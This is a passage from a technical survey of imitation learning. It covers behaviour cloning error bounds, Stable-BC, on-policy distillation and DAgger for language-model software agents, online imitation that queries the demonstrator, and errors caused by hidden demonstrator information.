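In their simulations, ordinary cloning did worst, a diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still, with no exponential growth in error. They attribute this to the stability of the system within each chunk. While a chunk runs, the policy does not respond to its own errors, and the offset shrinks by itself. The test system was the one built for the theorem, so these results support the explanation but do not show how large the benefit would be in a real car.

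Chunking also has a drawback. A car that commits to eight actions at five per second doesn't use new images for 1.6 seconds, and at 20 miles per hour it travels about 14 metres in that time. *Physical AI* treats deciding when new observations should replace an earlier action sequence as a separate design problem. The useful response time depends on the physical process. For example, correcting a grip may require much faster reactions than planning a task.

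The other solution is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first, with a smooth density and little probability near the edges. The policies must be smooth, and the demonstrator must stabilise the system, but the system need not be stable on its own. Once the error on the recordings is small enough, the error in operation grows only in proportion to *T*. One way to get this spread is to add random disturbances while the demonstrator drives. This has the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted images, but the corrections come from the demonstrator instead of a rule.

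### Stable-BC

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) leaves the recordings unchanged and adds a term to the training loss. This term penalises policies under which small deviations from the recorded states would grow.

Suppose a car's sideways offset from the centre of the lane is *x*, and the policy sets the sideways speed to *kx*. If every recording has *x* = 0, all values of *k* fit the data equally well. When *k* is positive, any offset grows, and when *k* is negative, the car returns to the centre. Stable-BC adds a penalty proportional to *k* when *k* is positive.

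In general the state includes the robot and its surroundings, and a matrix *A* describes how a small deviation *z* from a recorded state changes over time, $\dot z=Az$. Deviations die out if all the eigenvalues of *A* have negative real parts. The training loss is therefore

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\Big[\|a-\pi(s)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i(A)\big)\Big]$$

where the outer sum runs over the recorded states and actions, the $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of *A* at each state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some balance between the two terms is necessary. A policy that cared only about stability could settle at a recorded state and stay there without finishing the task.

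To compute *A*, the learner must know how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes the learner lacks this knowledge. Mehta and colleagues also give a version for a robot that knows only its own mechanics. It penalises instability in the robot's motion and discourages strong reactions to changes in its surroundings. The robot's deviation stays limited if the surroundings stay within a fixed distance of what the recordings show.

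That condition is restrictive when the robot's errors affect its surroundings. In air hockey, one of the paper's test tasks, a badly placed paddle sends the puck somewhere new, and a robot that hardly reacts to the puck will not hit it. The guarantee also holds only near the recorded states, because it relies on a linear approximation around them, so it does not cover a car that is already in the ditch.

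Mehta and colleagues tested Stable-BC in simulations with other agents, nonlinear motion and camera images, and in a study in which people taught a robot arm to play simplified air hockey. They report that its policies were more robust and effective than the baselines in every test. Because the method does not alter the training data, a designer can combine it with disturbed demonstrations or with DAgger's corrections.

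## A language-model agent trained on expert transcripts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process is a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the state. Training a model to predict the next token of recorded text is therefore behaviour cloning. The text so far comes from the demonstrator during training, but from the model itself in use.

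An agent that uses tools also gets replies. It writes a turn, which may contain reasoning and a command, and then a terminal, a website or a user responds. Before turn *t*, its input is the whole history

$$h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is one of the agent's own turns. Suppose an agent that repairs software edits the wrong file. The tests then fail with an error message that appears in none of the demonstrator's transcripts, and both the edit and the message stay in the input for the rest of the run. As *SAGE-OPD* (2026) notes, an early mistake can affect every later observation. *ATOD* (2026) adds that the environment replies between turns and not between tokens, which makes the turn a more natural unit than the token for deciding where an agent needs correction.

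The transition rules stay fixed here, because a command has the same effect whichever model typed it. A user also counts as fixed if their replies depend only on the conversation. The results below assume the transcripts contain everything the demonstrator knew, because otherwise the agent can draw false conclusions from its own tokens.

### Cloning whole transcripts

The quadratic bound for the drifting car suggests that long transcripts should be much harder to clone than short ones. Foster and colleagues prove that this need not be so. Their result is for cloning by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log loss, −log π(*a* | *s*) summed over the recorded actions. They measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution of transcripts and the demonstrator's:

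$$D^2=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi_I}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi_D}(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no transcripts in common. If the demonstrator always gives the same response to a prompt, and the imitator reproduces that entire response with probability 0.99, the squared distance is about 0.01.

Suppose the set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy. With *n* recorded transcripts, $D^2$ is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and *R*, the imitator loses at most $4RD^2$ in value. Together these give

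$$V(\pi_D)-V(\pi_I)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the transcript, *T*. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 transcripts and a reward of 1 for each task passed, the imitator's pass rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, with 95 per cent confidence.

The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once in a run. They visit the same states until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner can therefore estimate it from the demonstrator's transcripts, and the estimate still holds when the learner acts. The learner loses at most *R* in a run with a disagreement and nothing in a run without one.

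The bound can still depend on *T* through *R* or Π. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then *R* = *T* and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If the policy also has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with *T* too, and the bound becomes quadratic in *T*. DAgger can do better in that case if mistakes are easy to repair. The case matters less for transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they use the same parameters at every position.

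The older result still holds that an imitator with an average error rate of *e* per decision loses at most $T^2e$, but *e* itself may depend on *T*. Suppose each transcript has 1,000 decisions and the imitator goes wrong somewhere in one transcript out of ten. If each bad transcript contains a single mistake, *e* is 0.0001 and $T^2e$ is 100. If the imitator is wrong at every step of the bad transcripts, *e* is 0.1 and $T^2e$ is 100,000. The actual average loss is at most 100 in both cases, because nine runs in ten are perfect and the tenth can lose no more than 1,000. The older analysis of how much data cloning needs combined the high error rate of the second case with the amplification of the first. Foster and colleagues avoid this by bounding the share of bad transcripts directly.

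Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities, and the guarantee for random demonstrators is weaker. Its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total reward. Halving this term takes four times as many transcripts, where a deterministic demonstrator would need only twice as many. Because σ² is at most *R*², a task that the agent either passes or fails still has no dependence on *T*. With a reward at every step, the number of transcripts needed can grow with $T^2$.

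Interaction cannot improve these rates in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two deterministic candidate policies, in which every learner loses at least a constant times *T*/*n* when each step carries a reward. This holds even if the learner can query the demonstrator during its own runs and every mistake can be repaired with little loss of reward. For random demonstrators, a similar construction forces a loss of at least a constant times √(σ²/*n*), with probability at least one in eight. These are worst cases, so interaction may still help with particular problems.

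Foster and colleagues cloned agents for a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. They used runs of 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable. The loss hardly changed with length for the robot and fell slightly for the game. They also trained a small transformer to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and here the loss rose with length. They attribute the rise to the demonstrator, which needs a more complex policy for longer sequences, and they found that its network weights grew too. In every test the imitator had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy, which a small model copying a much larger one may not be able to do.

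### When the student cannot represent the teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where none of the student's possible policies matches the teacher's, in which the length of the transcript matters again.

For example, suppose a teacher always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the student can represent only two policies. Policy A copies the teacher exactly on 99 per cent of prompts, but on the rest it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of ½. Policy B gives the teacher's first token, which decides whether the answer is right, a probability of 0.1, and copies every later token exactly. For transcripts of *T* tokens, policy A has an average log loss of 0.01 × *T* × log 2 per transcript,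 which is 0.7 for 100 tokens and 3.5 for 500. Policy B's is 2.3 at any length. With enough data, cloning therefore produces A if the transcripts have 100 tokens and B if they have 500, although A succeeds on at least 99 per cent of prompts and B on only about 10 per cent.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a factor *C* to compare the learner with the best policy available to it. With unlimited data, the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is at most *C* times that policy's. For next-token prediction with the log loss, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and it has no limit if some candidate policies give the teacher's tokens a probability of almost zero. Distillation can avoid the near-zero probabilities simply by mixing a small share of the teacher's token probabilities into the student's when computing the loss, but *C* still grows with *T*.

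The transcripts contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares pairs of policies over whole transcripts and caps how much any one transcript can count, which keeps *C* constant. In the example, the cap would stop a few badly predicted transcripts from ruling out policy A. But the method has to search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant *C*, even for simple models with fixed features and a single set of linear weights.

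Asking the teacher for help does not always solve the problem either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that *C* must grow with *T* for any learner that finalizes its policy one step at a time. This includes Ross and Bagnell's early interactive method, which trains a separate policy for each step. The theorem has limited practical relevance because its proof uses a case where the best available policy has a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$. For a transcript of 100 tokens, even 100 times that distance is negligible.

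### Learning what the teacher values

A student can do as well as its teacher without copying it exactly. When a programmer names a variable while fixing a bug, a dozen names may be equally good. Predicting which one the programmer will choose is much harder than recognising that all of them will work. In a July 2026 paper, Viano and colleagues study learners that can do only the easier task. These learners can represent the teacher's value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then letting the teacher continue.

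Their algorithm, OVI, learns the steps of a task in order. For each step:

1. It runs the policy learned so far to reach a sample of states, and asks the teacher for an action in each.
2. It searches its set of candidate value functions for the one that most favours the teacher's actions over its own.
3. It shifts probability towards the actions that this function rates highly, then repeats the search and the shift many times.

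The learner never sees a reward. But the true value function is one of the candidates, so a policy that does nearly as well as the teacher under every candidate must do nearly as well under the true one. The number of queries this guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and with the fifth power of the length *T*, but does not depend on how complex the teacher's policy is.

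A learner that can represent the value function but not the policy needs these queries. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, and prove that an offline learner still needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. If the learner can represent only the reward function, the number of recordings it needs grows this way even with interaction, because knowing which states are rewarding is not enough to know which actions lead to them.

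Some offline learners fail even with unlimited recordings. Suppose an agent can begin a task with either of two commands, which are equally good if the teacher takes over afterwards. The teacher always uses the first. A learner that chooses actions by their value alone will use each command half the time. The second command leads to a state that the recordings never show, where the learner may have to guess what to do next. If it guesses wrong half the time, it fails in a quarter of its runs. Viano and colleagues prove that this type of learner cannot avoid an expected loss of at least 0.25 in a task with just three states.

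Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four small control tasks. The teachers were networks with 64 units per layer, and the students had between 2 and 64. At full size, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the students shrank, while OVI still did well at the smallest size. Querying the teacher was therefore not enough to make up for a student's small size, and what the student tried to learn from the answers also mattered. They argue that the same approach could make it much cheaper to train language models to reason, but they did not test this.

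### On-policy distillation

The usual way to add interaction to a language model's training is on-policy distillation. The student writes, and the teacher scores what it has written. One round of training for an agent goes as follows:

1. The student attempts a task. It writes each turn itself, and the environment carries out its commands and replies.
2. The teacher processes the same transcript. For each token the student wrote, it computes the probability that it would have given that token after the same history. It does not write anything itself.
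3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at each token.
4. An update to the student's parameters makes tokens less likely if the teacher rated them much lower than the student did, and more likely if it rated them higher.
5. The updated student attempts new tasks, and the process repeats.

The quantity to minimise is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the histories that the student produces:

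$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid h_t)}\right]$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the logarithm of their ratio is 3.9, a strong signal to make that token rarer. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.6, the logarithm is −0.7, and the token becomes more common. Because the average is over the student's own text, the student can do well by giving only a few responses that the teacher finds likely, whereas cloning averages over the teacher's text, so the student has to give some probability to everything the teacher does.

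On-policy distillation, like DAgger, trains on the states the student reaches, but the teacher only rates the student's actions instead of supplying its own. The method therefore needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

The method also relies on the teacher's scores in situations the teacher would not have reached itself. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower probability to the student's text with each turn, and that longer training barely reduced this effect. They take this as a sign that the teacher's scores become less reliable just when the student has gone wrong. The theory of DAgger has the same problem, because it assumes that the demonstrator's response is right in every state.

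Their solution is to have the teacher write all of the turns at the start of training, then reduce its share to zero by the time training is 80 per cent complete. They tested this on household tasks described in text, simulated science experiments and online shopping. A student with 4 billion parameters completed 25.4 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 21.1 per cent under ordinary on-policy distillation. Its teacher, which had 30 billion parameters, completed 27.7 per cent. They did not compare either method with training on fixed transcripts.

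Li, Zheng and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student completed more tasks when the teacher's help was gradually withdrawn (19.9 per cent) than when the teacher's share stayed constant at 25 per cent (16.1 per cent) or 75 per cent (14.8 per cent). Raising the constant share from 25 to 75 per cent did improve the average score for partial progress, from 34.4 to 35.9. They suggest that students with constant help never learn to recover without it. *State-OPD* (2026) instead organises the teacher's feedback around the states of the interaction, and reports far fewer runs in which the agent keeps repeating a failed action.

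### Comparisons with fixed transcripts

The clearest comparisons come from software repair, where an agent may need dozens of turns to find a bug, edit the code and test the result. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how far cloned agents drift from their teacher. They ran the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two of its students on the same tasks, turned each history into a vector, and compared the students' vectors with the teacher's at each turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and then widened more slowly.

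They then let a student start each task and had the teacher take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept a transcript only if the finished code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's part. This trains the student on how the teacher recovers from situations the student created.

Lauffer and colleagues tested a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. After training on 2,000 teacher transcripts, the student solved 31.2 per cent of the issues. Training on another 3,000 complete teacher transcripts raised this to 36.0 per cent. When takeover transcripts replaced about a third of those 3,000, for a total of 2,961, the student solved 40.0 per cent. The details of the data mattered as much as the interaction. The student solved only 31.8 per cent when it also trained on its own part of the transcripts, and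 36.4 per cent when the data included the few transcripts where an agent got stuck in a loop but still passed the tests.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared more methods on the same benchmark. Their version of DAgger treats each whole turn as one decision, and the teacher writes a smaller share of the turns as training goes on. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the training set had 2,338 tasks. The table gives the percentage solved of the 466 issues they could run.

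| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fixed teacher transcripts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher takes over | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

With 466 issues, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the difference between on-policy distillation and fixed transcripts for the smaller student could be due to chance. DAgger's lead over fixed transcripts is bigger, at 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one. The methods had equal budgets for collecting runs and updating the student, but a developer can reuse fixed transcripts for any number of students, while DAgger needs new runs and new answers from the teacher for each one.

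On-policy distillation improved the smaller student slowly at first. After 3,000 training samples, the student solved 13 per cent of a 100-issue subset with distillation and 20 per cent with DAgger. Li, Qiang and colleagues explain that a weak student's early runs soon become hopeless, so the teacher ends up scoring failures. They also measured the divergence between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities in situations the student had reached by itself. With fixed transcripts, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The rise suggests that more transcripts of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

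### When interaction is worth its cost

Theoretical results support offline cloning when the student can represent the teacher's policy, the task has a single pass-or-fail reward, and there are plenty of transcripts. Under these conditions, the length of the task doesn't affect the guarantee, and no interactive method has a better one across all problems. Students of the same size and design as their teachers are the best candidates for offline cloning.

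In these experiments, small students that must act over dozens of turns did better with some interaction, but most of their improvement came from fixed transcripts. In the comparison by Li, Qiang and colleagues, fixed transcripts account for 11.7 of the 16.1 points that the smaller student gained with DAgger, and 15.7 of the 22.1 that the larger one gained. It therefore makes sense to clone first and then add interaction where the student goes wrong. The most successful methods also kept the teacher's own turns in the data, either as complete transcripts or as a share of each run that shrank over time.

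These experiments don't show why interaction helped. The students may have been too small to represent their teachers, or they may have had too few transcripts. Training students of several sizes on increasing numbers of transcripts would help separate the two explanations.

The case for interaction also depends on having a teacher that can answer thousands of queries and an environment where the student's mistakes do no lasting damage. Software repair in an isolated copy of the code provides both. An agent that learns from a human expert, or that sends real payments and emails, may have neither, so its developers would have to rely more on recordings that include recoveries from mistakes.

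## An imitator that keeps learning while it acts

The methods described so far learn from many drives or many transcripts, each of which starts afresh. A program that answers emails as a software company's salesperson would can't start afresh, because the company has only one set of clients, and a client who has taken offence will still be offended when the next email arrives. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this example to motivate a setting in which the imitator acts in a single unbroken history, with no resets and no separate training phase. The imitator starts with no information about the person it imitates, but it can hand any decision back to the salesperson.

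The clients' replies may depend in any way, computable or not, on everything that has happened so far. The state is therefore the whole history, and no state occurs twice.

### Why the earlier guarantees fail

If 100 out of 10,000 independent transcripts contain a mistake, about 1 per cent of new transcripts will too, because they come from the same distribution. DAgger also relies on repetition, since each round runs a new policy from the same starting point. A single history provides only one sample, and the error rate in its first year of emails may not apply to the second, because by then the clients have reacted to the earlier emails.

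Bayesian prediction offers a different kind of guarantee, which does not require the steps to be independent. The learner starts with a list of candidate models and gives each a prior weight. When a wrong model's predictions differ from the true model's, the data on average shift weight away from the wrong model, which limits the total error it can cause. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the true model is on the list with prior weight *w*, the total prediction loss over an endless sequence is at most proportional to log(1/*w*). For half a million equally weighted models, log(1/*w*) is only about 13.

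That result assumes the learner sees every outcome. An imitator sees what the demonstrator would do only when the demonstrator acts.

### Asking when the models disagree

In the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, each model π gives the probability of every action the demonstrator might take after any history. Each step goes as follows:

1. The imitator computes each model's current weight from the decisions the demonstrator has made, $w(\pi\mid h_t)\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$, where the product leaves out the imitator's own decisions.
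2. It ranks the models by weight. A model joins the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. At most 1/α models can qualify.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator, who then makes the decision.

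Suppose a client asks for a discount, and the imitator has two models of the salesperson, a generous one with weight 0.7 and a strict one with weight 0.3. With α set to 0.05, both models are in the leading set.

| | Generous model | Strict model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the discount | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask the salesperson | – | – | 0.3 |

If the imitator asks for the discount and the salesperson refuses, the generous model's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.37. If the salesperson grants it, the weight rises to 0.78. If the imitator decides alone, the weights stay the same.

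After six questions in a row end in a discount, the strict model's weight falls below 0.05 and the model leaves the leading set. The imitator then has only one model to consult and never asks again. If the salesperson is in fact strict, this mistake is permanent. A strict salesperson has about a 5 per cent chance of giving six discounts in a row. A smaller α makes such mistakes rarer but keeps the imitator asking for longer.

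Taking the minimum also protects against inaccurate models better than averaging would. If a model with a weight of 0.1 gives a probability of 100 per cent to the salesperson insulting the client, a weighted average gives the insult a probability of at least 10 per cent. Under the minimum rule, the imitator won't send an insult on its own if even one leading model gives insults zero probability.

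### How often the imitator asks

Let *w* be the prior weight of the true model and |*A*| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The bound uses a cube because Bayesian prediction theory limits the sum of squared errors on the data the learner sees, and this learner sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ, which adds a third factor. The bound allows the imitator to keep asking forever, but at a falling rate. For example, if it asks with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the sum of cubes is finite, and it asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

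Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator chooses four yes-or-no features for each restaurant recommendation, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of the demonstrator and an α of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it queried the demonstrator on about 4 per cent of those steps.

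This α made the imitator very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model assigned a recommendation a probability of 0.22. The imitator used 0.11, because a model about four million times less likely was still in the leading set.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the simulation's result. If all the models start with equal weight, *s* is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the sum of 32,768 cubed probabilities cannot exceed 32,768.

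### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

As long as the true model stays in the leading set, the minimum for each action is no greater than the demonstrator's own probability. Adding the cases in which the demonstrator makes the decision gives

$$\pi_I(a\mid h_t)\;\le\;(1+\theta_t)\,\pi_D(a\mid h_t)$$

In the discount example, if the generous model is true, the client gets a refusal with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, exactly 1.3 times the salesperson's 0.1. Multiplying these factors over a whole history shows how much more likely the imitator can make that history. If the query probabilities over the history add up to 10, the factor is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion history stays below one in 45,000. A history that is impossible under the demonstrator remains impossible under the imitator.

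The difficulty is that a rare event may also be one in which the imitator asks for unusually long. The theorem has to allow for this, which weakens it greatly. Let *p* be the probability of an event within *t* steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. With the imitator in place, the probability that the event happens and the true model never leaves the leading set is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{27\,W(x)^3},\qquad x=\frac{(t^2s)^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}$$

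where *W*(*x*) is the number *y* for which $ye^y=x$. This bound is below 1 only if *p* is less than $e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. With two actions, two equally weighted models, an α of 0.0005 and 1,000 steps, *p* would have to be below about $10^{-428{,}000}$. The theorem is therefore important mainly as a proof that some guarantee is possible without resets.

The true model could also leave the leading set, with probability at most α/*w*, or 0.1 per cent in this example. Lowering this bound to one in a billion would require an α a million times smaller, which would make *s* $10^{18}$ times larger.

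The result about unlikely events also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Clients must react to what an email says, not to who wrote it, which rules out environments that respond to the policy itself. The demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on who made the earlier decisions either. A salesperson who gets out of practice because the imitator rarely asks for help would break this condition.

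### When the demonstrator is not in the class

These theorems all assume that one of the models is exactly right. In principle, this is easy to arrange by letting the class contain every program that runs in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. The class then includes demonstrators whose behaviour changes as they learn.

The parameter α has to be well below *w*, so *s* grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, which is enormous even for a short program. A program of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, has a weight of roughly $2^{-100}$, which makes $1/w^4$ about $10^{120}$. The imitator must also find the leading models among all these programs. Restricting the programs to linear time makes this search computable but not practical. The travel agency example was manageable because its half a million models were combinations of 12 features, which the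 program could track one at a time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision. This can quickly raise the weight of the true model if most of the wrong models soon make different predictions from it.

If no model is right, the imitator can become confident and wrong. Suppose the salesperson grants discounts only in the last week of each quarter, and every model ignores the date. The leading models will all settle on a discount rate of about 8 per cent. The imitator will then grant 8 per cent of requests all year round and hardly ever ask, because the models agree even though they are all wrong. Other interactive methods have a similar problem. Li and Zhang prove that a learner that must always choose its policy from a given class cannot in general guarantee that its average excess error shrinks to zero when the demonstrator is outside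 that class.

Practical systems measure disagreement in ways that take less computation. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several imitators and lets the demonstrator take over when they differ too much. Cohen and colleagues report that this and similar methods worked well in experiments, but always in environments that restart. Networks trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, as the models that ignored the date did.

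### Predicting actions and observations together

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues has no model of its environment, whereas the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues model their environment and their own actions jointly. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The weighted mixture of universes, ρ, provides a self-model $\rho(a_t\mid h_t)$ and an environment model $\rho(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. These agents seek reward and don't imitate anyone, but their theory shows what a joint model can add.

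Suppose two shops run software built on the same base model, and each must decide whether to hold its price or cut it. There are two equally likely universes. The software holds the price with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and within each universe the two shops choose independently. If an agent sees itself hold the price, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that its rival also holds is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it sees itself cut the price, the probability that its rival holds is 0.18. An agent that treats its action as an intervention would put this probability at 0.5 in both cases.

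This difference can change the decision. Suppose each shop earns 3 if both hold and 1 if both cut, while a shop that cuts alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Under the joint model's predictions, holding is better because it is worth 2.46 and cutting is worth 1.72. If the agent's action is not evidence about its rival, cutting is better because it is worth 3 and holding is worth 1.5. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately count actions as evidence, partly because this allows similar agents to cooperate. Counting actions as evidence can also mislead an agent, as when the imitator opened a till by chance and carried on as though a coach had arrived.

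Cohen and colleagues' imitator cannot represent this kind of similarity. Neither observations nor its own actions change the weights of its models. It also cannot predict that refusing a discount will lose a client, so it relies on the demonstrator to have taken that into account. In return, only the demonstrator has to be in its class, so the environment can contain rivals of any complexity that study the imitator's behaviour and adapt to it.

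A joint model needs the whole universe in its class, including any agents that are modelling it, which makes the requirement circular. If two agents each plan against a list of possible opponents, the first agent's best plan may not be on the second's list. Adding it changes the second agent's best plan, which may then be missing from the first's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some idealised predictors avoid this problem, but these are not practical programs.

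A joint model can also fail to predict what follows an action the agent has never considered. If every universe gives an action zero probability, the prediction of what follows it is zero divided by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random fixes this.

### Copying someone who is still learning

A salesperson gets better with experience, so a faithful imitator of one should too. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation learning as people now practise it cannot produce an imitator that keeps learning in this way. His main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error and changes its weights as it plays. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the program's moves over a million steps, during which the program improves at Breakout. The transformer's developers then freeze its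 weights and let it play. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data.

He accepts that a model can copy a learner at a particular stage. But to copy the learning, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes, each building on the last, using only the temporary values it computes as it reads its input. An ideal learner that considered every computable algorithm would discover the Q-network's learning rule and run it, but training a transformer only finds the frozen transformer that comes closest. Developers could program in a learning rule themselves, but the later improvement would then come from that rule, not from imitation.

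One reply in the discussion is that a language model can write notes to itself. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment: a model trained on text without linear algebra receives a shelf of textbooks on the subject. He expects it to fail, because it would read its own notes with the same weights it had used, unsuccessfully, to read the textbooks. His opponent replies that further training could teach a model to write notes it can understand. Nobody had tried the experiment when Byrnes wrote.

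A better reply is that Byrnes's argument is about transformers, not imitation. One commenter points out that a transformer's layers limit how many successive learning updates it can make in one pass, however long its input. A recurrent network has no such limit, because it carries a memory forward and revises it at every step. Learning algorithms usually apply the same update rule repeatedly, so a recurrent imitator might pick up the rule from short examples and then keep using it. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully until step 100.

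Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but expects it to be unworkable for large systems. The slot-machine result does little to settle this, because that method only keeps a count and an average for each machine. Byrnes proposes a harder test: stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best, then see whether the imitator overtakes it. A commenter offered a published experiment as a counterexample but later conceded that its graph did not show the imitator outperforming the play it had learned from.

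The class of linear-time programs contains learning algorithms, so Cohen and colleagues' imitator could in theory represent a salesperson who keeps improving. It would have to run a model of that learning as it worked, which fits Byrnes's view that there is no practical shortcut. An imitator that used less compute, with models that each describe the salesperson at a single time, would have to keep querying the salesperson to stay current. But it sends a query only when its models' predictions differ, and they may all predict what the salesperson used to do. Its developers would need to schedule some queries even when the predictions match.

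## A trader whose reasons are not in the record

The salesperson's imitator weighs its models using only the decisions that the salesperson made. A model cloned from whole histories treats its own earlier actions as though the demonstrator had chosen them. This causes errors when the demonstrator acted on information that is missing from the record.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell, perhaps from private data, whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The record contains the trades and the profits but not the private data. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on the record gives "buy" and "sell" a probability of ½ each.

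Suppose the next entry is "buy". If the trader made the purchase, a rise is certain:

$$P(\text{rise}\mid\text{buy})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0}=1$$

The model therefore predicts a profit with certainty, and it is right when the trader made the purchase. If the model instead samples the purchase from its own prediction, the purchase is unrelated to the price, and the chance of a profit is still ½. But the input is the same in both cases, so the model again predicts a certain profit. *Shaking the foundations* calls such errors auto-suggestive delusions.

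A larger model or a longer record would not help, because every recorded purchase did come before a profit. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar error in language models. A model asked who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell" at random. The people who wrote its training text usually had a reason for naming an author, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and repeats the mistake as it continues writing.

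### Actions as interventions

The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(*a*), and only what comes from outside as evidence. Let *u* be the hidden cause, here the direction of the price. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the two ways of updating are

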